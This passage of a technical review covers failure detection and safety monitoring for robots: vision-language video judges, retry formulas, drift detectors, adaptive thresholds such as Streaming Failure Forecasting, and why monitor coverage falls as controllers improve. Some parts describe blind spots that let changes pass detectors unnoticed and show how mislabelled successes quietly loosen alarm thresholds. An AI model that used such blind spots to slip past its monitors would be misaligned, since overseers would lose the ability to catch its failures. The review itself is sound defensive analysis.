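Clear instructions may help models write better checks. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back after a failure, the share of failures missed by new Seaquest programs fell from 69% to 6%. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100%. These were software tasks, so it is uncertain how much robots would benefit.

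### Video judges

Wan and colleagues report that, on real robots, pretrained vision-language models have become the usual replacement for a simulator's success check. Sentinel's video judge checks for a lack of progress while the robot works. Other video judges use the instruction and a recording of the completed attempt to decide whether the robot succeeded.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally rather than being staged or edited. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77.

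A balanced accuracy of 0.77 means that recall exceeds the false-alarm rate by 0.54 (twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1), a figure that can be compared with Bedi's. Judges often did well when the object that had moved showed that the task had failed, and Gemini 3 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on one set of real-robot tasks. No judge exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on precise contact, so recall exceeded the false-alarm rate by at most 0.20.

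Bedi's camera detector scored 0.93 on peg insertion using only three numbers from one image. Unlike FailBench's judges, it was trained on labelled examples of the same task from the same camera. An operator whose robot repeats one job in a fixed work-cell may therefore do better with a small, task-specific check than with a general video judge. Bedi's result comes from simulation, so this needs testing on real parts.

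Training for failure detection in general did not have the same benefit. All five judges trained for this purpose did slightly or clearly worse than the general models they started from. One, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but almost 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures. On a balanced subset of FailBench, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

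FailBench uses the outcome labels supplied by each source, and the team inspected only about a quarter of the attempts by hand, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be wrong labels. Newer models might also score higher than the judges tested, which include GPT-4o from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025.

### Why judges accept failed attempts

Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B, the second-best judge, wrote for some of its errors. When the images were ambiguous, the model tended to answer "success". In one failed attempt to stack objects, its reasoning ended: "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." It also counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had carried it to the hole but turned it only halfway. The team examined a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure, so these cases do not show how common each kind of error is.

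The model judging the recordings was sometimes wrong even when the evidence was visible. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stayed empty, but the model's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In another, the model output "success" even though two of its three camera views showed some grapes on the table. In the third view, the grapes looked as if they were in the gripper.

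More reasoning did not solve the problem. Gemma's explanations averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones. A majority vote of the three best judges reached 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, and cost about three times as much.

Cropping the video helped slightly. One model selected the part of the image needed to judge the outcome, and another judged only that part. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

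In the hypothetical fleet with 10,000 episodes a day and 200 failures, a balanced accuracy of 0.77 can mean different workloads. A judge with 77% recall and a 23% false-alarm rate would miss 46 failures and flag 2,254 successful episodes. A judge that labels more episodes as successes might have 60% recall and a 6% false-alarm rate, so it would miss 80 failures and flag 588 successful episodes. For this reason, Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the two error rates separately.

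### Retrying until the judge reports success

Many robots try again when a check reports a failure. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents Thea, a system that judges the result of each manipulation step and can repeat a failed one. The retries help more when Thea's judgments are more accurate.

Their formula shows how retries affect the result. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, *α* the chance that the judge is right, and *k* the maximum number of attempts. The chance of a retry after each attempt is *r* = *p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*α*, and:

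chance of a true success = *pα*(1 − *r*ᵏ) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose that *p* is 85%, *α* is 90% and the robot can make five attempts. The step then actually succeeds 98.0% of the time, up from 85%, but the robot records a success 99.95% of the time. About 1.9% of steps are false successes and only 0.05% are recorded as failures, so the failure log misses nearly all the remaining failures.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the judge's errors are independent. On a real robot, a failed attempt may damage the object, and the same camera angle may cause the same error in the judge each time. Wang and colleagues argue that a good system can also improve its chance of success by changing its approach after a failure, but that depends on the judge detecting the failure.

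### What a camera cannot show

Images have the same limit as telemetry, since no video judge can tell apart two outcomes that look the same from every camera. For example, a connector may touch its socket without locking, and the robot's hand or the connector itself may hide the gap. Four of FailBench's sources include force or sound recordings, which might reveal such contact, but the judges received only images and the instruction.

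Damage inside an object can be just as hard to see. Suppose the Erlangen robot squeezes the connector cable hard enough to break a wire inside its insulation, then places the bag correctly. The finished box would look normal from every angle, and only an electrical test or a customer complaint would reveal the break.

Some failures happen after the recording ends. A bag may lie flat during the recording but shift when someone moves the box, so that the lid no longer closes. Waiting one more second before ending the recording would catch a falling stack of blocks but not a bag that shifts an hour later. An operator would have to trace the later problem to the original episode, which requires a record of which robot packed each box and when.

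## Drift, alarm thresholds and monitors that keep learning

A monitor that works well in a robot's first week can fail a year later, even if nobody has changed its code. Gripper pads wear down, the lighting changes, a supplier delivers different bags, and developers replace the policy with a newer version. Drift is any change of this kind that happens after the monitor is installed.

Drift can shift a monitor's scores up or down, so that the monitor raises too many or too few alarms. An operator can correct this by moving the alarm threshold. Drift can also change the order of the scores, so that failures no longer score higher than successes. No threshold will then separate the two, and the operator needs a different score.

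### Changes in the inputs and changes in the outcome

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, from real drift, in which that relation changes. If the packing robot in Erlangen receives bags with a blue print and packs them as well as before, the drift is virtual. A supplier's switch to a connector cable with brittle insulation causes real drift, because more cables break in the gripper while the images and joint readings look the same as before.

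Detectors that compare recent inputs with earlier ones need no outcome data, but they would react to the harmless blue print and miss the brittle cable. Detectors that track the error rate need the correct outcome of every episode, so they would notice the brittle cable only if somebody tested the cables and entered the results.

### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up deviations that are too small to trigger an alarm on their own. Gupta's SafeContract includes one, although the paper reports no test of how well it detects drift. It starts from a p-value, the share of calibration scores that are at least as extreme as the new one, and updates a sum *S*:

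*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ − *α*)

Here *u*ₜ is 1 if the p-value is below *α* and 0 otherwise. With *α* = 0.05, each unusual reading adds 0.95 and each ordinary one subtracts 0.05. If the share of unusual readings doubles from 5% to 10%, the sum rises by 0.05 per reading on average and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after about 100 readings.

Under stable conditions the average change is zero, but the sum still wanders by chance. With an alarm limit of 5, this would cause a false alarm about every 600 readings. A fleet with 10,000 episodes a day and one reading per episode would get more than a dozen false alarms a day. Subtracting 0.08 instead of 0.05 would pull the sum back towards zero, but then a lasting rise from 5% to 7% would rarely trigger an alarm. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023) notes that cumulative sums take little computation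 but depend heavily on such settings.

An exponentially weighted average gives recent episodes more weight:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *λ*)*z*ₜ₋₁ + *λx*ₜ

If *x* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, *z* estimates the current failure rate. Khan and Sadaoui mention a suggested value of 0.2 for *λ*, which would be a poor choice for a robot that rarely fails. At a normal failure rate of 2%, the standard deviation of *z* is 4.7 percentage points, so an alarm limit three standard deviations above normal is about 16%. A single failure raises *z* to at least 20%, so every failure would count as drift. With *λ* = 0.01 the limit drops to 5%, but *z* then averages over about 200 episodes and responds slowly.

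### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether recent readings could come from the same distribution as earlier ones. KSWIN, one of the 15 detectors that Khan and Sadaoui review, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For every possible value, it compares the share of readings at or below that value in each of two windows, and takes the largest difference. It raises an alarm if:

distance > √(−ln *α* / *n*)

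Here *n* is the number of readings in each window. With *α* = 0.05 and 50 readings, the distance has to exceed 0.24. If one site contributes 5% of the readings, a change there can shift these shares by at most 0.05, so detecting even a complete change at that site takes about 1,200 readings per window.

Longer windows delay the detection of sudden changes. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) describes how fast drift calls for a small window and slow drift for a larger one. Some detectors adjust the window's length automatically, but no method in Khan and Sadaoui's comparison was best on every dataset. A detector based on Fisher's exact test did best on artificial data with sudden drift, but worst among similar methods on two real datasets. The real datasets contained electricity prices and network traffic, so the ranking may not hold for robots.

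Comparing two windows of data misses some changes even with unlimited data. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) identified these changes for three common detector designs in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*.

| Earlier data | Changes that raise no alarm |
|---|---|
| A sliding window directly before the current one | Any pattern that repeats with the length of the window |
| A fixed reference period | A later pattern that repeats with the length of the window and has the same average as the reference |
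| All past data | Changes within the initial reference period, if conditions then stay at that period's average |

Suppose the sun shines into a work-cell every afternoon and makes the robot fail more often. If the detector compares two windows of exactly one day, each contains one sunny afternoon, and the detector finds no difference. Ignoring a regular cycle like this is sometimes useful. In a test on a drinking-water network, one-day windows flagged weekends as drift, while one-week windows mainly flagged a leak. But the window length also determines which patterns the operator accepts as normal, so a robot that fails every Monday would go unnoticed with one-week windows. Combining detectors with different windows reduces these blind spots.

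The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also misses changes in how signals relate if it checks each signal separately. For example, a joint's commanded and measured positions can each keep the same distribution even though the measured position no longer follows the command.

### A baseline that moves with the decline

Many dashboards compare today's success rate with a recent average. Suppose a robot's success rate has long been 95% and then starts falling by 0.1 percentage points a day. The operator has set an alert for any day when the rate is more than 3 points below the average of the previous 30 days.

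| Day | Success rate | Points below the starting rate | Points below the 30-day average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 94% | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 92% | 3.0 | 1.55 |
| 60 | 89% | 6.0 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 85% | 10.0 | 1.55 |

The alert never fires, because the average falls along with the success rate and stays about 1.5 points above it. For an average over the previous *n* days, the gap settles at the daily decline × (*n* + 1) / 2. With a 30-day average and a 3-point threshold, any steady decline slower than about 0.19 points a day never triggers the alert. An alert that compared the success rate with the original 95% would fire on day 31.

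The drawback of a fixed baseline is that the alert fires every day if the robot takes on a harder product and its success rate settles at 90%. An operator can use both a moving average to catch sudden drops and a fixed baseline to catch slow ones, and change the fixed baseline only after someone has explained why the current rate differs from it. Both comparisons need enough data. With 100 episodes a day and a true success rate of 95%, chance alone gives the daily rate a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

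In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a detector with a moving baseline on a simulated two-armed robot that inserts a peg. In each of four runs, the robot's software went through 13 rounds of training, and in three of those rounds the team replaced the new version with a deliberately damaged one. The detector restored the previous version if the reward, a measure of progress on the task, fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

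The detector caught nine of the twelve versions that the team had damaged by adding random noise to their parameters, and it raised no false alarms. All three misses occurred in the same run, in which the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%. The last drop would have been 19.2% if measured against the mean of the preceding rounds instead of the median, and the detector would have caught it. In a separate test, the detector never fired with at most 40% as much noise, and it fired in 5 of 12 trials with 70% as much.

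The detector can miss a large decline that happens in small steps. If every new version earned 7% less reward than the one before, its reward would be only 13.5% below the median of the previous three, too little to trigger an alarm. After ten versions, the reward would have fallen by more than half.

Qin and colleagues also tried a pre-release check that compared each new version with the current one over 30 episodes and rejected it if its reward was more than 10% lower. The check rejected all twelve damaged versions, as the team had expected from the size of the damage, but also 22.5% of the undamaged ones, some of which may really have been worse. Because it compares each version with its immediate predecessor, a series of 7% declines could pass this check too.

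### Changes at one site, or in something nobody records

In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), three sites have success rates of 88%, 86% and 72%, and the fleet average is 82%. Someone who sees only the average can't tell that one site is doing much worse than the others. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that even an improved fleet average can hide a decline on one version of a gripper. Suppose a new policy raises success from 95% to 97% on nine tenths of the robots but lowers it from 95% to 80% on the rest, which have an older gripper. The fleet average still rises, from 95% to 95.3%.

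Aguiar and Cano use the term "local drift" for changes confined to part of the data, which they consider hard to detect because most of the data stays the same. Tracking each combination of site and task separately makes these changes easier to find but leaves little data for each comparison. With 20 sites and 10 tasks, a fleet that runs 10,000 episodes a day averages 50 episodes per combination, and at a 2% failure rate only one of those fails on average. If each of the 200 combinations has its own alert with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the operator gets an average of two false alarms a day.

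Some changes don't appear in any site's data. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) simulated worn gripper fingers by reducing their friction to a tenth of its original value. The failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 26% to 37%, although the fingers looked the same on camera. A detector that compares images could not detect this wear until objects began to slip. If no sensor registers the slipping either, the operator has to measure the wear directly, for example with a regular pull test.

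### What a conformal threshold guarantees after a change

A conformal threshold keeps false alarms near the chosen rate only while conditions stay the same. If a lamp fails and makes every image noisier, successful runs will tend to score higher than those used for calibration, so false alarms will become more frequent.

Suppose scores from successful runs follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at their 95th percentile. If drift raises all scores by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. If drift lowers them by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.4%. If the scores of failures have fallen as well, the monitor now misses more of them, even though the operator may welcome the drop in false alarms.

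Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the limit continuously. Their method predicts a range for each new value and checks whether the value falls inside it. After each check, it updates the error rate *α*ₜ at which it calculates the next range:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − *e*ₜ)

Here *α* is the target error rate, *γ* is the step size, and *e*ₜ is 1 if the value fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. An error makes the next range wider, and a correct prediction makes it slightly narrower. In the long run, the share of errors approaches the target even if conditions keep changing. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that the ranges adapt slowly if the step is too small.

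Adjusting a monitor's threshold in this way can restore its false-alarm rate but cannot improve how it ranks episodes. If failures and successes have the same distribution of scores after a change, any threshold flags the same share of both. At the target false-alarm rate of 10%, the fleet's monitor would flag 980 of the 9,800 successful episodes and 20 of the 200 failures, missing 180 failures a day. In a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès recommend using recent data to update the underlying model as well as the distribution of its scores.

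### Refitting the last layer after each episode

Jadhav and colleagues' method, Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), updates both the score and the threshold. Before deployment, the team trains a small network to predict failure from a VLA's internal values, and the network's hidden layers then stay fixed. Each time the policy plans new actions, these layers output 128 numbers, and SFF appends a constant and the share of the time limit that has passed. The failure score is a weighted sum of these 130 numbers, and SFF updates the score by changing only the weights.

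After each episode, SFF learns whether the robot succeeded and chooses the weights *θ* that minimise the following sum, apart from a small term that stabilises the calculation:

Σ *ρ*ᵃᵍᵉ × (average squared error in the episode) + *a*‖*θ* − *θ*₀‖²

The error is the difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Averaging within each episode keeps failures from dominating the sum just because they last longer. The factor *ρ* gradually reduces the influence of old episodes. At 0.999, the value used in all tests, an episode still has 94% of its influence after 60 more episodes. The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, *θ*₀, until there are enough outcomes to justify a change.

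SFF finds the best weights by solving a single system of 130 equations, so it does not need to store past episodes. On one processor core of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, it took 2.18 ms per policy call. An earlier version retrained the whole network during deployment, but the hidden layers barely changed and the ranking was never clearly better than without retraining.

### Simulated changes in lighting, objects, camera and grip

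The team tested SFF on SmolVLA, a small VLA, in five sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. Each test began with 200 normal episodes for training and calibration, followed by blocks of 60 episodes. Each block had a different condition, and the monitor received no signal when the condition changed. The table gives the conditions for LIBERO-10, the main test.

| Condition | SmolVLA's failure rate |
|---|---:|
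| Normal | 26% |
| Warm light at half brightness | 40% |
| Red objects | 47% |
| Camera moved by 3 cm and 3° | 47% |
| Finger friction reduced to a tenth | 37% |
| Warm, dim light and red objects | 62% |
| Red-brown walls (meant to be harmless) | 27% |

The main baseline for SFF was the same monitor with its weights frozen. Another baseline, detect-and-reset, ran a two-sample test for drift and retrained the network on recent episodes whenever it detected drift. The next table shows AUROCs for episodes 21 to 60 after each change, calculated within each task so that a monitor could not score higher by recognising which tasks were harder.

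| Tasks | Frozen | Detect-and-reset | SFF | SFF minus frozen [95% interval] |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 | +0.030 [−0.0004, +0.063] |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 | +0.050 [+0.017, +0.081] |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 | +0.021 [+0.005, +0.037] |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting situations | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 | +0.033 [+0.011, +0.056] |
| LIBERO-Spatial, the team's own policy | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 | −0.008 [−0.028, +0.010] |

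SFF ranked failures better in four of the five tests, but by small margins. On LIBERO-10 it passed the one-sided significance test that the team specified in advance (p = 0.026), although the two-sided interval just reaches zero. It did not help with a version of SmolVLA that the team trained themselves. Three of the five tests use the same LIBERO-Spatial tasks, so their results are not independent.

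Other methods sometimes did better. A novelty score that used no outcomes reached 0.805 on LIBERO-Goal, but only 0.663 on LIBERO-10. A version of SFF that started from the 200 normal episodes, without regularization towards the original weights, outperformed SFF on four of the five sets.

Detect-and-reset did worse than the frozen monitor everywhere. In the tests used to design SFF, detect-and-reset raised its alarm a median of 17 episodes after the change and then had to learn from few examples. Earlier detection might not have solved the problem. Resetting SFF's weights to their original values at the exact moment conditions changed lowered its AUROC by 0.020 to 0.094, because what it had learned under earlier conditions was still useful under the new ones.

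### Recorded runs on real robots

Jadhav and colleagues also used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on SO-101 robot arms, which people had labeled for success. They fed the recorded observations back into each policy to recalculate its internal values, and used a task only if the resulting actions closely matched the recorded ones. They trained the monitors on 10 runs of one task, set the threshold with another 5, and tested the monitors on the remaining runs before switching to a different task or policy version without signaling the change to the monitors. SFF kept its learning settings from LIBERO-10.

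| VLA | Runs | Frozen | Full reset at the switch | SFF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

After a switch, the frozen monitor performed close to chance, and SFF's average advantage over it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.077 to 0.162). In deployment, the timing of a task or policy change would normally be known, so the fairer comparison is with a monitor that is fully reset at the change. Against that monitor, SFF's advantage falls to 0.044. The team chose to compute the averages and the full-reset comparison only after seeing the main results, so this evidence is weaker than the planned comparisons for individual VLAs.

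SFF needs time to learn after a switch. Both monitors had an AUROC of 0.53 in the first 10 runs, but in runs 21 to 30 SFF reached 0.71 while the frozen monitor had 0.51. Most of the benefit might come too late for a robot that changes tasks every few episodes. Before the switch, SFF did worse than the frozen monitor (0.56 against 0.62) because updates based on so few outcomes added more noise than information. The probe from *SAFE* did better than both (0.68).

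For π0, the frozen monitor's AUROC barely changed after the switch (0.582 before, 0.581 after), so SFF improved a monitor that had been weak from the start. The result also depends on how strongly SFF pulls the weights towards their original values. With a pull ten times as strong, which some of the simulated tests used, SFF's advantage over the frozen monitor shrank to 0.043 on average and vanished for π0.5.

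Even an AUROC of 0.656 means that a success scores higher than a failure in about a third of comparisons. The team did not report a false-alarm rate for a real robot because the recordings include only five calibration runs, too few to set a 10% threshold. The team has not yet tested SFF on a robot while the robot is working.

### How elapsed time can make a monitor look perfect

Failed episodes in the LIBERO tests run until the time limit, so a simple timer can detect them. Jadhav and colleagues found that a timer could flag all failures on LIBERO-Spatial with a false-alarm rate of 10.1%. The timer only has to go off after about 90% of the successful episodes have ended.

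A monitor can benefit from the same effect without measuring time. Suppose that a score has a 1% chance of exceeding its threshold at each planning step, whether or not the robot is failing. It will trigger an alarm in 12% of successful episodes if they last 13 steps, and in 25% of failed episodes if they last 28. The score appears to detect failures only because longer episodes give it more chances to exceed the threshold.

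To remove this advantage in simulation, the team compared scores only up to the length of each task's shortest successful episode. On the real robots, they used the length of each task's shortest run, successful or not. Elapsed time alone then had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. SFF uses elapsed time as an input, but removing it changed the average AUROC on the real runs by only 0.001.

A timer is still useful for detecting that a robot is late, but a monitor meant to predict failures should raise its alarm sooner. On LIBERO-10, SFF raised an alarm in 48% of failed episodes before they had run as long as the shortest successful episode, compared with 39% for the frozen monitor. The study did not record when each failure became irreversible, so some of these alarms may still have come too late to prevent the failure.

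### A threshold that moves after successes

An alarm can be false only if the episode succeeds, so SFF changes its threshold *τ* only after successes:

new *τ* = *τ* + *η*(*A* − *α*)

Here *A* is 1 if the monitor raised an alarm during the episode and 0 if it didn't, *α* is the target false-alarm rate and *η* is the step size. With the study's values, *α* = 0.1 and *η* = 0.05, a success with an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without one lowers it by 0.005. The increases and decreases balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm.

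After *N* successes, the share with an alarm can differ from the target by at most (1 + *η*) / (*ηN*), or 21/*N*, which is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes. The rule therefore allows up to 21 more false alarms than planned, and all could occur under the same condition. In simulation, SFF's overall false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9%, but it rose to 19% to 37% when the light and the objects changed together. SmolVLA failed in 62% of these episodes on LIBERO-10, which left only about 23 successes per block for adjusting the threshold.

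Updating the threshold after every episode would limit alarms to 10% of all episodes, including the failures that SFF should flag. In a test, this raised the threshold so far that SFF flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% when the threshold was updated only after successes.

### How false successes raise the threshold

The rule treats every outcome label as correct. If a robot leaves a connector half inserted and records a success, a good monitor may correctly raise an alarm during the episode, but the rule counts the alarm as false and raises the threshold by 0.045. It takes nine successes without an alarm to lower the threshold by the same amount.

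The long-run effect follows from the rule. The calculation below is a derivation, and Jadhav and colleagues did not report such a test. Let *q* be the share of recorded successes that are false, *r* the share of these on which the monitor raises an alarm, and *f* the false-alarm rate on true successes. Because the rule keeps the alarm rate on all recorded successes at *α*:

(1 − *q*)*f* + *qr* = *α*, so *f* = (*α* − *qr*) / (1 − *q*)

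A 10% false-alarm target means that 10% of recorded successes trigger an alarm. If 5% of those successes are really failures and the monitor flags 80% of them, the threshold has to rise until only 6.3% of true successes trigger an alarm. If 10% are really failures, which is near the top of the range that Song and colleagues found for policies in one simulated benchmark, only 2.2% of true successes can trigger one. The higher threshold also misses more of the failures that the robot records correctly, but the operator's dashboard still shows the intended 10% false-alarm rate.

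When enough recorded successes are false, the rule limits the share of them that the monitor can flag. Since *qr* cannot exceed *α*, *r* cannot exceed *α*/*q*. If *α* is 10% and 20% of recorded successes are false, the monitor can flag at most half of the false ones in the long run, even if it never raises an alarm on a true success.

If the robot instead records a true success as a failure, the rule ignores the episode. If this happens mostly in clumsy episodes with high scores, the remaining successes will have lower scores than true successes as a whole. The threshold will then be too low, and true successes will trigger more alarms than planned.

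Wrong labels also affect the score, because SFF learns to give low scores to episodes that resemble a false success. Jadhav and colleagues tested this by reversing outcome labels at random, though they still set the threshold using correct labels. With 20% reversed, SFF's AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real runs. Errors from a real success check are probably more harmful than random ones, because the check may mislabel the same type of failure every time, and SFF would then learn to treat that type as a success.

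Episodes that were recorded as successes but triggered an alarm matter most, and an operator may already have someone looking at them. In the example with 10% false successes, the false-alarm rate returns to about 10.2% if that person checks the actual results and removes the false successes before the threshold changes. The remaining error comes from false successes that triggered no alarm.

### When an alarm stops the robot

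In the SFF tests, alarms never interrupted an episode, so the monitor always received the outcome. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. The threshold then changes only after successful episodes without an alarm, each of which lowers it by 0.005. Starting at 0.7, it would reach 0.5 after 40 such episodes. As the threshold falls, the monitor stops more and more episodes that would have succeeded, and no update raises it again. This prediction too follows from the update rule and is not a reported result.

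Jadhav and colleagues tested how interruptions affect SFF's score. They let half of the episodes with an alarm continue and withheld the outcomes of the other half, which changed the AUROC by between −0.019 and +0.006. As in the test with reversed labels, they still used every outcome to set the threshold. To use the rule on a robot that stops after an alarm, an operator would have to let some of these episodes continue under supervision or have a person judge whether each stop was necessary.

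## Why a better controller can make a safety monitor less effective

A safety monitor intervenes when it detects a hazard, for example by making a car brake. Its coverage is the share of the hazardous situations created by the controller that it resolves. If coverage were a fixed property of the monitor, developers could calculate the crash rate of each new controller from a simple product:

crash rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

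A controller that creates 100 hazards over some distance would crash 22 times if its monitor had a coverage of 0.78, meaning that it prevented 78% of the crashes. This calculation would save a lot of testing, because crashes of a mature car are so rare that measuring their rate directly takes an enormous amount of driving. Developers could instead measure coverage once, in simulation, and after each update measure only how often the new controller gets into trouble. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory", because coverage depends on the controller as well as on the monitor.

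### Coverage is an average over types of hazard

Suppose a car's controller creates two types of hazard. In type A, the car fails to slow down for a stationary vehicle straight ahead, and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes. In type B, the car turns towards a pedestrian at the side of the road, and the monitor prevents only 30%. The monitor's overall coverage, meaning the share of all these crashes it prevents, is the average of 90% and 30% weighted by how often each type occurs, so it changes whenever training changes the proportion of each type. The table compares the original controller with two possible successors over the same distance.

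| Controller | Type A hazards | Type B hazards | Crashes prevented | Crashes | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 78 | 22 | 0.78 |
| Successor 1 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Successor 2 | 10 | 35 | 19.5 | 25.5 | 0.43 |

Successor 1 has learned to stop for vehicles and is otherwise unchanged. Coverage drops from 0.78 to 0.50, but the car crashes less often, so a fall in coverage is not harmful in itself. Successor 2 also creates more type B hazards. Its total hazards fall from 100 to 45, but its crashes rise from 22 to 25.5. With the old coverage of 0.78, the formula would have predicted 9.9 crashes.

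Each type A hazard leads to 0.1 crashes on average and each type B hazard to 0.7, so one additional type B hazard cancels out the benefit of avoiding seven of type A. If the car avoids 70 type A hazards but has more than ten additional type B hazards, it becomes less safe.

An operator who relied on telemetry would probably misread the second update, because the monitor's successful interventions fall by 75%, from 78 to 19.5, which looks like a large improvement.

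In *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) explain the same problem for programs in general. In their example, a program calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2, and a simple checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or clearly above the input. For an input of 1.5, the correct result is about 1.00. The checker catches the error if a faulty program returns 1.2, but misses it if another returns 0.5. The two programs could fail equally often, and the checker's coverage would be 100% for one and zero for the other. Popov and Strigini conclude that the reliability of a program and its checker together cannot be predicted from the reliability of each part alone.

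The total variation distance, which limits what a detector can achieve, also limits how much a monitor's overall coverage can change. If the monitor still catches the same share of each type of hazard, its overall miss rate can rise by at most the distance between the old and new mixes of hazards. For successor 1, type A's share falls from 80% to 33%, a distance of 0.47, so the miss rate could rise from 22% to at most 69%. It rises only to 50%, because the monitor also catches some type B hazards and misses some of type A. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a similar term in its bound on the probability that a monitor misses a fault.

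Some safety models still assume that a car is equally likely to overlook any hazard. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) do this in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. They take the frequency of hazards from recordings of human drivers on German motorways, assuming that an autonomous car would behave similarly and encounter similar situations. They acknowledge that overlooked hazards may differ in kind from those that are easy to detect, but they do not include this possibility in their model.

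### A simulated car at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs with a controller that learns. They trained a single neural network to drive a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves through trial and error. The safety monitor used no machine learning and had its own sensor, a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor estimated the relative speed of objects ahead from two successive scans and triggered emergency braking if the car was too close to stop in time.

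The team planned 150 trips, each through 15 randomly chosen locations, and combined them with four traffic settings and four random variations to give 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded run with the monitor switched on. They allowed it to brake only in the two seconds before the recorded crash (28 metres at the car's top speed of 50 km/h), because earlier braking could have changed the trip so that the car never met the same hazard.

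The table shows how the results changed from the second stage of training to the fifth.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

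In all four settings, switching to the later controller made the car crash less often without the monitor but more often with it. The largest increase came with twice as many vehicles, where the car crashed 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it. Crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 to 0.31 per km, while those it could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per km.

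A developer who measured coverage at the second stage and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km at the fifth stage, averaged over the four settings. The actual rate was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low. The developer would also have expected the rate to fall by about 31%, but it rose by 13%.

Over the whole of training, from the first stage to the fifth, the monitored car's crash rate fell by 32%, even though average coverage fell from 73% to 58%. As with successor 1 in the example, the controller's improvement more than made up for the lower coverage. Training can therefore appear to have helped or harmed, depending on which two versions a developer compares.

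### How much the experiment proves

The fall in coverage is well supported, but the rise in crashes is less certain. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each run could have at most one crash, so each controller had at most 600 crashes in each traffic setting. Even with that many crashes, the 95% interval for the 18% increase would be roughly −4% to +45%. For the average increase of 13% over all settings, the interval is about 2% to 26%. These intervals don't account for both controllers driving the same trips, which could make the comparison more precise. The five controllers also come from one training process, and another might have produced a different pattern.

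The cause is also uncertain. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the controller learned to handle many situations that had previously required the monitor, so a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard for the monitor. This is plausible, but they did not sort the crashes by type of hazard. If the later controller drove faster, for example, coverage could have fallen even if the types of hazard stayed the same, because the monitor would have had to stop the car from a higher speed.

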